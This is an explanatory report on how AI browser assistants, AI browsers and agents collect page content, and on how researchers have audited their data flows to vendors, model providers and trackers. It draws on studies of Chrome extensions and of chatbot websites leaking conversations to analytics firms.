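# Data collection by AI browser assistants: tracking, profiling, personalisation and how to audit them

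## What browser assistants are and what they can reach

An AI browser assistant is software in a web browser that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise the pages a person visits, answer questions about them or act on them. Someone reading a long contract can ask for its main terms without copying the text, and someone with six hotel pages open can ask which hotels take dogs. The assistant has to read the pages to do this. In most products that researchers have examined, it then sends the text to a company's servers, because the language model runs there and not on the user's computer.

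### Four forms of assistant

An extension is a small program that a person adds to an ordinary browser. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten assistants, including Sider, Monica and Merlin, extensions that each had between one and four million installations at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also offers an extension for Google's Chrome browser. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* describes its "Side Chat", a panel beside the page where a user can ask about the page's contents.

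Browser makers also build the panel into their own browsers. Chrome has Gemini, Google's assistant, and Microsoft's Edge has Copilot. Microsoft retired Edge's separate "Copilot Mode" in May 2026, when it moved the features into the browser itself. According to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026), Copilot can now draw on a user's open tabs, browsing history and past chats, in each case with permission.

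An AI browser is a whole browser designed around an assistant. The main surviving example is Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, which was still receiving updates in October 2026 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). OpenAI launched Comet's best-known rival, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported the following July that Atlas would close on 9 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms the closure. The ChatGPT desktop app includes two replacements, a built-in browser and a "cloud browser" that runs on OpenAI's servers.

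The fourth form is the agent, an assistant that clicks, types and submits forms itself to complete a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents and places five in a browser-based category. It separates these from chatbots with web search, which mostly retrieve and summarise, because a browser agent can run in the background, start on a trigger and carry out transactions directly. Google's auto browse in Chrome was at first limited to the company's two most expensive AI subscriptions. On 4 December 2026, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google was extending it to a cheaper plan in the United States and India. Microsoft offers "Browse with Copilot" to Premium subscribers in the United States. Perplexity now requires what it calls Computer credits for Comet's browser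 control, a change that annoyed existing subscribers, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026).

These types of assistant overlap. OpenAI's Chrome extension is also an agent. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work in a person's regular Chrome and fill out forms on sites where they are already signed in. Comet is a browser, a sidebar and an agent at once. For questions about data, a product's label matters less than which software handles a page and who runs that software.

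### From click to answer

Suppose a person has logged in to a clinic's website, opened a test result and clicked "summarise this page" in an extension's side panel.

By that point the clinic's server has sent the page, and the browser has used it to build the DOM (document object model), a live, structured copy of the page that it uses to draw the screen. The DOM contains all the page's text, including paragraphs the user would have to scroll down to see.

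An extension reaches the DOM through a content script, which is code that it places inside a web page to read and change the contents (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025, *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*). Each extension has a manifest, a file that lists the sites on which it may run and the browser functions it may use. An assistant meant to work anywhere can request access to all addresses, and Chrome shows the user the permission request at installation. Once the user accepts, the content script can run on a clinic's page just as it can on a recipe page.

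Content scripts have limited powers, so for many tasks, such as contacting other servers, they rely on the extension's service worker, a background component that runs separately from any page. When the user clicks, the content script copies text from the DOM and passes it to the service worker in an internal message. The service worker then sends the text to the vendor, the company that makes the assistant, along with the user's request and anything else the vendor has chosen to include, such as the page's address or details of the user, the device or the earlier conversation.

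Software on the vendor's server typically adds the vendor's standing instructions and sends everything to a language model. Some vendors run a model themselves. Many pay a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the test result also reaches another company, whose name the patient may never have seen. The summary returns by the same route and appears in the panel.

The first party is the company whose product the person is using, here the assistant's vendor. A third party is any other company that receives the data, such as an outside model provider or an analytics service. With Gemini in Chrome, Google makes the browser, sells the assistant and provides the model, so a page can pass through every stage without reaching a third party. Fewer companies then receive the data, but one company holds more of it.

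Other designs change parts of this route. One of the ten audited extensions, ChatGPT for Google, skips the vendor's server and sends requests from the browser straight to the user's own ChatGPT account. A built-in sidebar needs no content script, since the browser already has the page. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) found that, in early 2026, clicking "Summarize page" in Firefox's AI Mode wrote a prompt containing the tab's title and text. This method was unusually open, because the user could read the prompt in the chat window. Agents read the page many times, since they have to look at it again after each action. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that page text, screenshots and records of tool use become stored data once they enter the agent's working context. A cloud browser loads the page on the vendor's machine, so there is no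 transfer from the user's computer to observe.

An auditor who controls a laptop can intercept the data it sends, and can also read an extension's code, since Chrome's current rules require all executable code to be in the installed package. Neither technique shows what the vendor stores on its server or passes on to a model provider. The auditor has to infer that from the assistant's answers or rely on the vendor's own statements.

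### Why the position is revealing

An assistant in the browser can be present on every site a person visits, and it needs no cooperation from those sites. By comparison, a website records what visitors do on that website, and a search engine records queries and the results people click. Advertising networks follow people more widely, but only across sites whose owners have installed the network's code.

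Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one web origin (roughly, one site) from reading a page from another. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read the bank account page open in the next. The policy does not automatically restrict an assistant, because the assistant is part of the browser or has permissions that websites lack.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages and questioned seven assistants about them to find out what they could read: Brave Leo, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. All seven could use text outside the visible part of the page. They could also read pages as they appear to a logged-in user, including email, medical portals and bank statements that no search engine indexes, although Atlas in its agent mode could do so only if the user had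 logged in there. The assistants differed most in their access to other tabs. Copilot read tabs from unrelated sites freely, while Gemini, Claude and Leo did so only after the user had added them to the request. Comet read other tabs only if they were from the same site, and Firefox read none.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that these results show what each assistant did when asked, not what it could do. A model may decline to report text that the software has already given it, so a negative result is weak evidence that the text stayed on the user's machine. Atlas also no longer exists, and Microsoft reworked Copilot in Edge three months after the tests.

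According to Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome*, opening the assistant shares the current tab by default. Users can change this setting, and they can add up to ten open tabs. If a shared tab contains a Google Doc, Gemini may fetch the entire document from the user's account instead of relying on the part in the tab.

Nine of the ten extensions in the 2025 audit required users to log in, and Gemini in Chrome requires users to sign in to the browser. An account number is a persistent identifier, a value that lets a vendor link separate visits to one person. Cookies and hashed email addresses can also serve this purpose. With such an identifier, the vendor can combine otherwise unconnected page summaries into a history of one person's browsing.

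Browsers have always been able to read every page, since they draw them, and this caused little alarm. Assistants change where the contents routinely go. To summarise a page, an assistant sends its text to a language model, which usually runs on another computer. Whether a company collects more than a request needs has to be measured product by product, because access alone does not establish it.

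### Tracking, profiling and personalisation

Tracking, profiling and personalisation are distinct practices, though public debate about assistants tends to conflate them. Tracking is collecting and linking records of what a person does. Profiling is storing and analysing those records to draw conclusions about the person. Personalisation is using those conclusions to change what the person is shown or told. The definitions of profiling and personalisation closely follow Vekaria and colleagues.

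If someone reads three pages about mortgages and the assistant's vendor logs the page addresses under one account number, the vendor has tracked the reader, even if it deletes the log a month later without analysing it. If the vendor's software also adds "probably buying a first home" to the account, the vendor has profiled the reader. The vendor might use that label only in an internal report on its customer base, without changing the reader's answers. Personalisation begins when the reader asks about good places to live and the assistant favours small flats and starter loans because of the label.

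Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) summarises a lawsuit that two users of the Comet browser filed against Perplexity on 27 November 2026. They allege that extensions bundled with Comet send Perplexity the full address of each page, with a device identifier and a visitor identifier, before the user opens the assistant and even after the user has switched off access to browsing history. Full addresses can contain search terms. The plaintiffs suggest that Perplexity uses the addresses to prepare suggested prompts such as "Summarize this article", and the reported claims are about sending addresses, not building profiles from them. No court has tested the allegations, the filing includes no independent measurements, and Perplexity had not answered when the summary appeared.

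Tracking, profiling and personalisation also require different evidence. Intercepted traffic can establish tracking but not profiling, which happens on a server. An answer that looks personalised may draw only on something the user typed a minute earlier.

### Who is under suspicion

Security researchers begin a study with a threat model, which states who might harm whom and who stands to gain. In the model that Vekaria and colleagues use, the user is the victim and the assistant is the "adversary", a standard security term that does not imply ill will by the vendor. They assume the assistant's primary goal is to personalise answers, with tracking as a secondary goal that serves it. Model providers and trackers (third-party services, such as Google Analytics, that record what people do) are "beneficiaries", which may profit from data they did not actively set out to gather.

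Treating a browser assistant as an adversary is somewhat awkward, because the user installed it and asked it for help. Sending a page to a server is data collection, but it is also the service the user requested. An audit that treats the assistant this way therefore has to separate the data a task needed from any other data the assistant sent, and reasonable people will disagree about where to draw that line.

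Extensions that pose as AI tools to steal data are a different problem. Seetharam and colleagues screened 5,551 AI-themed Chrome extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 and found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported. Adding 187 already known from public disclosures brought the total to 341, of which 29 exploited the appeal of generative AI. TinaMind appears in both groups, since the list of 29 includes its version 2.13.0, taken from an earlier disclosure, and a later version was among the ten assistants in the 2025 audit.

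### Earlier audits

Researchers were using these methods to study ordinary browser extensions years before extensions included language models. In 2019 the "DataSpii" leak exposed the browsing histories of millions of people through their extensions. Vekaria and colleagues describe several larger surveys. In one, Chen and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of Chrome extensions, with more than 60 million users between them, could leak sensitive information such as browsing history or passwords. In another, Ling and colleagues found that 92 per cent of extensions collected data in ways that contradicted their own policies or stated practices, though this figure must depend a good deal on how strictly one reads a privacy policy. These studies examined what data left the browser, but covered little of what companies did with it afterwards.

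Voice assistants were hard to study because they processed data in the cloud, where researchers could not watch. For *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2024) created new accounts, used each one to ask questions that fitted an invented persona, and then used legal rights of access to request the labels that the company had attached to the account. Over 20 months they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries. Apple's Siri produced no labels. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant did, sometimes only after days. Google also labelled some accounts that had never been used to ask anything, so a profile is not always based on behaviour. The 2025 audit of browser assistants intercepted traffic, as studies of browser extensions had done, and used an invented persona, as *Echoes of Privacy* had.

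## How assistants read pages, forms and searches

Assistants that summarise the same bank statement may send very different data to their vendors. One might copy the whole page, including parts the user never scrolled to, while another sends a screenshot or only the page's address. The method limits what the vendor can learn from a single click and explains many of the gaps in the assistant's answers.

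### Ways of reading a page

An extension collects the most from a page by copying its full DOM. Its content script takes the HTML, the code that contains the page's text, headings, links and image addresses. The copy can include text the website has hidden, such as the items in a collapsed menu. Some extensions keep only the text, so the copy is smaller but almost as revealing.

Even a full copy can miss content in a shadow DOM. This is a separate tree of elements that a web developer attaches to one part of a page so that the site's other code and styling cannot interfere with it. The browser displays the shadow tree like the rest of the page, but the ordinary commands for searching or copying a DOM stop where it begins. A content script has to be written to find and read each shadow tree separately, or it will miss the contents.

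Vekaria and colleagues blame the shadow DOM for problems the extensions in their audit had with Netflix, Tinder and the bank Chase. The extensions' answers omitted or garbled the titles on a Netflix home page, a user's dating preferences, and the transaction amounts and last four card digits on a Chase account. The paper also suggests that most extensions treat private pages with care, since incomplete answers were concentrated on those pages. But if the shadow DOM is the explanation, the extensions missed the card digits by accident, and a routine update could expose them.

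When a user types into a form, the browser stores the text in the field's current value, separately from the page's HTML and ordinary text. An extension that copies only the HTML and ordinary text will miss what the user typed, but code that reads each field's current value will capture it, even before the user presses "submit".

An assistant can also read only the part of the page on screen. TinaMind seems to have done this in the audit, and it often failed to reproduce numbers even from that part. A screenshot also misses whatever is further down the page, but it captures charts, text inside images and shadow content because it records what the browser has drawn.

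Browser makers have better tools than extension developers. *Annotated Page Content (APC)* describes a page reader in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome, Edge and Comet are based. The reader uses the layout tree, the browser's plan of what to draw, instead of the DOM. This tree includes text the user has not yet scrolled to, but excludes scripts and anything else the browser does not draw. The reader records the names and current values of form fields. It leaves out audio, video and two kinds of graphics, and passes on PDFs as raw files.

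Chromium's page reader omits the contents of a password field unless the user has made the password visible, and a further rule covers sensitive payment fields. Neither rule covers a Social Security number typed into an ordinary text box. Chromium's data format also has room for a screenshot, so a single record can hold several versions of the same page. The developers of each AI feature decide how much of the available data to send.

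In a server-side fetch, the assistant sends the page's address to the vendor's server, which requests the page itself. The server is not signed in as the user, so a clinic's or bank's website shows it a login screen. It can read a public news story almost as well as the user can, although some sites vary prices or language by visitor. Website owners can recognise some of these requests by name in their logs. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) lists ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User as names assistants use when fetching a page to answer someone, separate from those of the crawlers that build search indexes or gather training data.

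With server-side fetching, the vendor receives the page's address and can see from it what the person is reading. If a private document is open to anyone who has the link, the address also gives the vendor's server access to the document.

On Google's results page, an extension can read both the query and the results. In the audit, Monica, Sider and Merlin sent both to their vendors, and Merlin included the top ten results with their addresses, icons and the text Google displayed. Search results help a model with recent events that were not in its training data, but they also show the vendor what Google selected for that user.

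### Intercepting the traffic

The audit by Vekaria and colleagues remains the main measurement of how much page content assistants send. The team selected the ten most-installed Chrome Web Store extensions that could respond to a Google search in a side panel, chat about any page and summarise it. They picked 20 websites, each from a different category. Ten were public, including CNN, Reddit, Wikipedia and Amazon. The other ten held private material behind a login, including a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook, Chase, the course platform Canvas and the workplace chat service Slack. The team tested each extension once on each site, for a total of 200 runs.

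The researchers did the browsing by hand and used their own accounts on the private sites. In each run, they started Chrome with an empty profile, installed the extension, signed in to it and opened the test page. On the health portal, they clicked through to the record of one medical visit. They then used the summary feature and asked the assistant set questions about the page. The health portal questions were which primary care doctors the page listed and what the visit was for. For Chase, they asked for the last four digits of the account or card number and the largest amount spent that month.

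Browsers encrypt nearly all web traffic, so an ordinary network log shows which servers an extension contacted but not what it sent them. The team therefore used mitmproxy, a free program that intercepts traffic between the browser and the internet. Chrome would normally reject the connection because mitmproxy has no trusted certificate for the server being contacted, so the researchers added mitmproxy's own certificate to Chrome's list of trusted authorities. Mitmproxy could then decrypt each request, save a readable copy, encrypt the request again and pass it on.

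The resulting file mixes the website's own traffic with the extension's. To separate them, the team used the origin header, a line in a web request that identifies where the request came from. When an extension's service worker sends a request, this line contains "chrome-extension://" followed by the extension's ID, which anyone can look up in the store. Requests from code that the extension has placed inside a page lack this label, so an auditor has to recognise them by other signs, such as their destination.

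In an appendix on repeating the work, Vekaria and colleagues estimate that each extension takes 30 minutes of browsing and 15 minutes of analysis. That seems optimistic for 20 sites, but it shows that this kind of audit needs little more than a laptop and some time.

The figures of ten extensions and 200 runs come from the preprint. The version Vekaria and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 covers nine assistants. A news page from the University of California, Davis, where several of the researchers work, lists the nine, and Wiseone is not among them.

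Two product names have caused confusion. "ChatGPT for Google" is not an OpenAI product, and "Copilot: AI Assistant", which had about 30,000 installations, is not Microsoft's Copilot. Dataconomy (2025) and BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* attributed that extension's results to Microsoft. Digital Watch's *AI browsers accused of harvesting sensitive data, according to new study* made the same mistake and also wrote that some tools kept tracking people during "private browsing". In the study, a private space was a website behind a login, not a browser's private or Incognito mode.

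### What sets off collection

Some assistants act only when the user calls on them, while others also react to what the user does elsewhere in the browser. The main automatic trigger in the audit was a web search. Sider and Copilot: AI Assistant began preparing their own answers beside Google's results as soon as the user submitted a query. A user who searched Google for a symptom therefore also disclosed it to a second company, even without meaning to use the assistant. Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Merlin used both automatic and manual triggers, and the other five always waited for the user.

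The table below lists each extension's trigger, as reported in the preprint. The last column shows whether the extension's store listing declared that it collected website content.

| Extension | Installations at the time | Trigger | Declared website content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 4 million | Automatic | Yes |
| Monica | 2 million | Mixed | No |
| ChatGPT for Google | 2 million | Mixed | No |
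| Merlin | 1 million | Mixed | No |
| MaxAI | 800,000 | Manual | No |
| Perplexity | 500,000 | Manual | No |
| Harpa | 400,000 | Manual | Yes |
| Wiseone | 90,000 | Manual | Yes |
| TinaMind | 50,000 | Manual | No |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | 30,000 | Automatic | No |

The researchers also checked the extensions' traffic for passive tracking and found that none of the ten logged scrolling, clicks or navigation from page to page. The extensions collected data when people used the assistant or ran a search. This finding deserves as much attention as the more alarming results, because an extension with access to every site could record everything a person does online, and much of the worry about these products assumes that they do.

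The ten well-known extensions had a clean result, but the test sessions were short, and Chrome updates extensions automatically, so later versions may behave differently. Harpa and MaxAI also sent events labelled "page_view" to an outside analytics company, and Vekaria and colleagues do not explain whether these could occur while the assistant was idle. New or obscure extensions may also behave worse than the popular ones tested. In their study of malicious extensions, Seetharam and colleagues counted 41 new AI-summary extensions in the first months of 2025, up from 16 in 2023.

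### What the extensions took

When the researchers asked for help, the extensions sent their vendors a lot of private data. Assistants could answer questions about anything on the health portal, from the patient's details to an entire medical history. Some extensions collected email addresses and whole threads from Gmail, and assessment scores, exam results and overall grades from Canvas. Harpa collected the health records, academic records and personal messages in full. The researchers consider some of this a breach of American health and education privacy law, but that depends on whether those laws apply to the vendors.

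Merlin was the only extension that collected what the user had typed into forms. On the refund page of the IRS, the US tax agency, it sent its vendor the Social Security number that the researcher had entered. An assistant doesn't need that number to summarise the page, and this is the study's clearest example of an assistant taking more than its task required.

The other cases are harder to judge, because the researchers had asked for summaries and a remote model needs the page to write one. Vekaria and colleagues call this collection "implicit" because the user may not realise that asking for help sends the page to the model. Many users probably don't realise this, but the problem is as much their understanding as the software, and clearer warnings would partly fix it.

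A stronger complaint is that some assistants collect more of a page than they need. Vekaria and colleagues told their university's news page that some extensions took the full HTML and all the text of a page whatever the question, while others took only what was on the screen. Someone who asks which doctor they saw does not need to send ten years of diagnoses. Since some products managed with less, taking everything was a design choice, though a defender could reply that an assistant cannot know in advance which part of a page holds the answer.

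The preprint is inconsistent about how many extensions collected the full DOM. In the results section, Harpa collects it on all 20 sites, while Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica extract "webpage contents" on all 20. The conclusion instead names Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant as the two that collected full DOMs. Some of this may be loose wording, since the results table distinguishes a full capture, which includes links, from a plain one with only the text, title and address. An extension could therefore extract the contents of every page without collecting the whole DOM. The table grades the assistants' answers separately, because an assistant can receive a page and still answer badly.

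The published version's abstract states only that assistants "often" collected full page content, without giving a count. According to the conference appendix, collection ranged from partial text to the whole DOM, depending on the extension. Harpa is the only extension on both of the preprint's lists, and the university's account also describes it as collecting everything from the page. Any ranking of the others would be unreliable, especially because the team tried each combination of extension and site only once.

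The store declarations in the table poorly match what the assistants collected. Merlin declared that it collected personal information and location but not website content, although it took page contents and form entries. Vekaria and colleagues report that Harpa's store page promised "we do not collect or sell userdata" while also declaring that it collected personal information, browsing history and website content.

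The set questions also tested whether an assistant would recognise a sensitive page and decline to analyse it. Perplexity and Wiseone declined on the pornographic site, but both then included links to pornography among their suggested follow-ups.

### Two designs that collected less

Intercepted traffic showed that, to summarise a page, Perplexity's extension sent the page's address to Perplexity and received the location of an uploaded file in reply. Vekaria and colleagues inferred that Perplexity's server had fetched the page itself. On the health portal, that server would have received only what is visible without logging in. They called Perplexity the most private assistant in the study.

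This protection meant that the assistant could not help with a medical record or a bank statement. It was also incomplete. The preprint lists the page's title among the data in a server-side fetch, and a title can be revealing. In Gmail, for example, the tab's title includes the subject line of the open message. Perplexity's store listing nevertheless declared that the extension collected no data.

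Wiseone asked for explicit consent on each new website before it would work there. Users could accept it on a recipe site and refuse it on a health portal, a choice that the standard Chrome permission for all sites does not present. Consent to a whole site is still rather broad, because a person who accepts Wiseone in Gmail for one newsletter also accepts it for a letter from a lawyer. The evidence for this design comes only from the preprint, because the published study omits Wiseone.

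### Built-in assistants and AI browsers

We know of no comparable traffic study of a built-in assistant or an AI browser. The large traffic studies of 2026 covered chatbot websites. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) covers the 20 most popular chatbots, and *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers 42 chat platforms. For Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, the best available evidence is what Google and Microsoft write about their own products. A company's statement that it collects something is usually reliable, but its documents are much weaker evidence that it collects nothing else.

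Google asks people to opt in the first time they use Gemini in Chrome. After that, opening the panel or starting a new chat shares the current tab by default. According to Google's help page, Gemini also gains access to tabs that the user opens from a chat or from a tab they have already shared. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini collects the address and content of these tabs, including some content that "might not be visible to you". If the user asks Gemini to find a page they visited earlier, it also collects the relevant addresses from their history.

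It is unclear from these documents whether Google receives the page as soon as the panel opens or only when the user sends a question. The difference matters to someone who opens the panel by mistake while looking at a bank account. An auditor with mitmproxy might be able to find out which happens in an afternoon.

According to Microsoft's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge*, a user's question may be accompanied by the web page's address and title, its content or screenshots of it, and the user's browsing history. If the user opens Copilot without asking anything, Edge uses only the title and address to suggest prompts. In an earlier copy of that document, Microsoft wrote that Copilot used the web page's content and the user's open tabs for these suggestions. Microsoft either changed the product or corrected the description.

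Microsoft has also changed how it describes the handling of ordinary questions. In 2025, it gave "Help me plan a trip to Cannon Beach" as an example of a prompt that did not need the open web page. For such prompts, Edge shared the page's address and title, the prompt and the earlier conversation, but no page content. Microsoft's newer page uses the same prompt as an example of a request for which Copilot analyses shared browsing data. Edge may therefore share more of a person's browsing data with such a question than it did a year ago.

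According to Microsoft's guidance for workplaces, the page context available to Copilot includes PDFs, Word documents and other local files open in the active tab. A contract that has never been online can therefore become part of a prompt.

Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* reports how the Comet browser works, based on reverse engineering of its code and messages. When Comet's agent has a task, Perplexity's servers send commands to an extension that comes with the browser. One command returns the page's accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers prepare for screen readers, in which each button, link and text box has a reference the model can use. Another converts the page's HTML into lightly formatted text. The agent can also work from screenshots, click at exact points on the screen and fill in forms.

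All of this happens in the user's own browser, where the user may be signed in to a bank or a clinic. In the 2025 audit, Perplexity's extension did not reach private pages because a server fetched the pages. Comet's users therefore don't have that protection. People may learn very little about one product from an audit of another, even when both come from the same company.

The lawsuit against Perplexity alleges that Comet sends data even between requests, which the ten extensions did not do. Zenity Labs found that another of Comet's bundled extensions gives Perplexity's web app access to browsing history, frequently visited sites and the contents of tabs, so that it can tailor suggestions to what the person is doing. This finding doesn't show how much of that data Comet sends, or when. Measuring that would require a traffic study like the one Vekaria and colleagues ran on extensions.

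## Where the data goes: vendors, model providers and trackers

Page text that leaves the browser goes to the assistant's vendor and then usually to a model provider. Analytics, advertising and session-replay companies may also receive some of the text or details about the user, although the assistant can answer without involving these companies.

### The vendor and the model provider

The vendor's server receives more than the question and the page. Vekaria and colleagues found that the ten extensions sent different combinations of account details, chat identifiers, timestamps, time zones and cookies. Merlin, MaxAI, Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant also sent earlier parts of the user's chats. The last two kept every chat in a database inside the browser and sent the whole history with each new question. Although a model needs the last few messages to follow a conversation, it can summarise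 a recipe without last month's chats.

The intercepted traffic included some of the standing instructions that vendors add to the user's question. Harpa's template had a slot for user details, and one completed version began "My name is John Gabb. I am in London". If Harpa's server forwarded that text unchanged, as Vekaria and colleagues inferred, the model provider received a name and a city along with the question. TinaMind's instructions contained the date, time zone and preferred language, which help with questions such as what is open nearby.

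It can be hard to tell which company runs an assistant's model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the most common default, but Sider, Perplexity and Harpa each listed a default model under their own name. These names don't show whether the vendor runs the model itself or buys access to another company's. ChatGPT for Google was easier to check because it contacts OpenAI directly from the browser.

### What the extensions sent to trackers

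Software companies use analytics services to count users and see which features they use. Advertising services record visits so that advertisers can measure their campaigns and reach the same people again. Session-replay services record a page's contents and the user's actions so that a developer can play back the visit.

Vekaria and colleagues report that five of the ten extensions sent data to Google's analytics services or to Mixpanel, an analytics company that also offers session replay. Merlin's case was the most serious because its service worker contained Google's tracking script, which sent Google Analytics the user's query exactly as typed. Google already had any query that began as a Google search, so the disclosure matters mainly for questions typed into Merlin's own panel.

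Harpa and MaxAI sent Mixpanel the addresses of the current page and the page before it. They also sent event names such as "chat_ask" and "command_run", with a timestamp and identifiers for the chat and session. The timestamped addresses form a partial browsing history, limited to the moments when the extension reported something. MaxAI also used its content script to load Mixpanel's code into the web page itself, where the code's requests are not labelled as coming from the extension.

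Sider and Merlin sent user and chat identifiers to google-analytics.com, and TinaMind sent them to analytics.google.com. The difference matters because browsers attach cookies by domain. TinaMind's requests went to a subdomain of google.com, so they could carry the cookies Google uses to recognise a person across its services. Vekaria and colleagues argue that a developer could use this connection to show TinaMind's users targeted advertisements in places such as Gmail. They found the data flow that would make this possible but did not observe any such advertisements.

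These results describe extension versions that are now well over a year old. More recent research on trackers has concentrated on chatbot websites, where people type directly to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Three studies published in 2026 measured such sites, but none tested an assistant that reads other pages. They are still useful because they explain in detail how a conversation reaches a tracker, often without anyone having decided to send it.

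### How trackers collect conversations by accident

Developers usually add a tracker to a website by pasting in a short script. By default, many of these scripts report the page's address and its title, the text on the browser tab. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", an example from *Penny for Your Prompts*. Chatbot websites give each conversation its own page, with a title generated from the user's first message. A script that reports page titles therefore sends the tracking company a short summary of what the person asked.

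Page addresses can also contain the user's question. You.com put the entire prompt into the address, so any tracker that recorded addresses received the prompt. Perplexity's addresses included roughly the first 30 characters of the opening question, according to LeakyLM, a May 2026 report in which researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid examined four chatbots.

Most chatbots use a random identifier in the address instead. The identifier reveals nothing about the conversation unless other people can open the link. On Grok, xAI's chatbot, conversations were open by default to anyone with the link. *LeakyLM* therefore treats a leaked address as a possible leak of the whole conversation, but acknowledges having no evidence that any tracker opened one. The blogger ndurner, in a critique also titled *LeakyLM*, objects that this risk applied only to Grok and some Perplexity settings, and that the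 report's framing was too dramatic for ChatGPT and Claude. That seems right, although sending a chat's title to an advertising company discloses information even if nobody can open the chat.

Session replay can collect the most data. It copies the DOM, which on a chatbot's page contains the conversation. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft's replay service, Clarity, captured the prompt from the text box before the site had generated a title. Developers can set replay tools to mask text, but they have to remember that the page contains private conversations.

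Some leaks come from ordinary page features. *Tracking Conversations* reports that when given the prompt "pregnancy test near me", Genspark embedded a Google map whose URL contained the full prompt. Genspark could have worked out the location on its own server and sent Google only the coordinates.

A title or prompt becomes more sensitive when the recipient can attach it to a name. *Penny for Your Prompts* describes how a tracker can do this. When a person creates an account, the tracker sets a cookie and its script captures the email address from the sign-up form. When the person later asks about a medical symptom, the tracker receives the conversation's title with the same cookie, and can connect the symptom to the email address.

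Some sites send trackers a hash of a user's email address, which is a fixed-length code computed from it. A given method always produces the same code for the same address. If a chatbot and a shoe shop both use that method and send a tracker the hash of one customer's email, the tracker can recognise the customer on both sites, even though the code looks anonymous. *Tracking Conversations* found Perplexity sending such hashes to Singular, a marketing analytics company, and the image generator SeaArt sending them to TikTok.

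### The 2026 studies of chatbot websites

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, comes from IMDEA Networks and expands on LeakyLM. Its design differs from those of the other two studies, both American, as the table shows.

| Study | Services | What the researchers did | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracking Conversations* | 20 chatbot websites | Sent one prompt per session, in about April 2026 | Normal and private chats |
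| *Penny for Your Prompts* | 42 chatbot websites, 17 of them for education, health or law | Sent two prompts and moved between the chats, in May 2026 | Types of email account, and separate user actions |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Nine services on the web, eight of them also as Android apps | Analysed the software and its traffic, in a manuscript from September 2026 | Cookie choices, subscription tiers, privacy settings and access controls |

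In *Tracking Conversations*, 17 of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one third party during a normal chat, and 15 sent a third party the conversation's address or identifier. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity the text of the conversation, including readable parts of the answer. On ChatOn, this included advice on which pharmacy chains sell pregnancy tests. The privacy policies of all three services listed some of the companies that received data, but not Clarity.

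Seven of the 20 chatbots offered private or temporary chats. In these, the researchers found a few requests to third parties, but none that carried chat content or the user's identity. This is encouraging, but the services' notices about private chats mostly concern storage, model training and personalisation, so a vendor might be able to restore the trackers without breaking any promise. LeakyLM says tracking on the four chatbots it studied occurred "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode". If that refers to the chatbots' own private chats, it conflicts with the other study, and one session per chatbot is not much evidence for settling the matter.

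*Penny for Your Prompts* found more leakage of content. Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. (The 21 includes iAsk twice, for its ordinary and companion modes.) A single prompt on a general-purpose chatbot triggered an average of 540 outgoing requests, 118 of them to trackers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, together received more than 70 per cent of the tracker traffic from those chatbots.

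The researchers then checked whether the recipients could connect a conversation to an email address. On 15 of the 21 leaking platforms, one company received both. On eight of those 15, the company could link them because they arrived in the same request or shared an identifier such as a cookie. On the other seven, it would have had to guess from something like the user's IP address. The researchers had asked the legal chatbots about immigration status, among other things. One of these chatbots, AI Lawyer, sent the conversation's title and the user's email together to both Meta and ByteDance.

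Health chatbots leaked the least of the specialised groups, which is perhaps surprising given how health services make money elsewhere on the web. The only health chatbot on the list of platforms that leaked a title or prompt was iAsk's companion mode, which sent a prompt about anxiety and poor sleep. Education services leaked the most, but SciSpace alone accounted for about 80 per cent of their leaking requests. Because each group contained so few services, these differences reflect individual products more than whole industries.

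The researchers worked from the eastern United States and accepted every request for tracking consent, so their figures apply to people who click "accept". Oliveira and colleagues looked at what happens when people refuse. They identified 44 third-party organisations across nine services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8 per cent of the third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies. That figure doesn't measure how much data the services receive or how sensitive it is.

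LeakyLM gives a clearer picture of what a refusal achieved on particular sites:

- On Grok, rejecting cookies stopped data from going to Meta and TikTok, but Google Analytics still received each conversation's address and title.
- On Claude, it stopped the flows to Meta and to Datadog, a monitoring company. Intercom, which provides the customer-support panel, still received the user's email address and, about every two minutes, the address of the open page.
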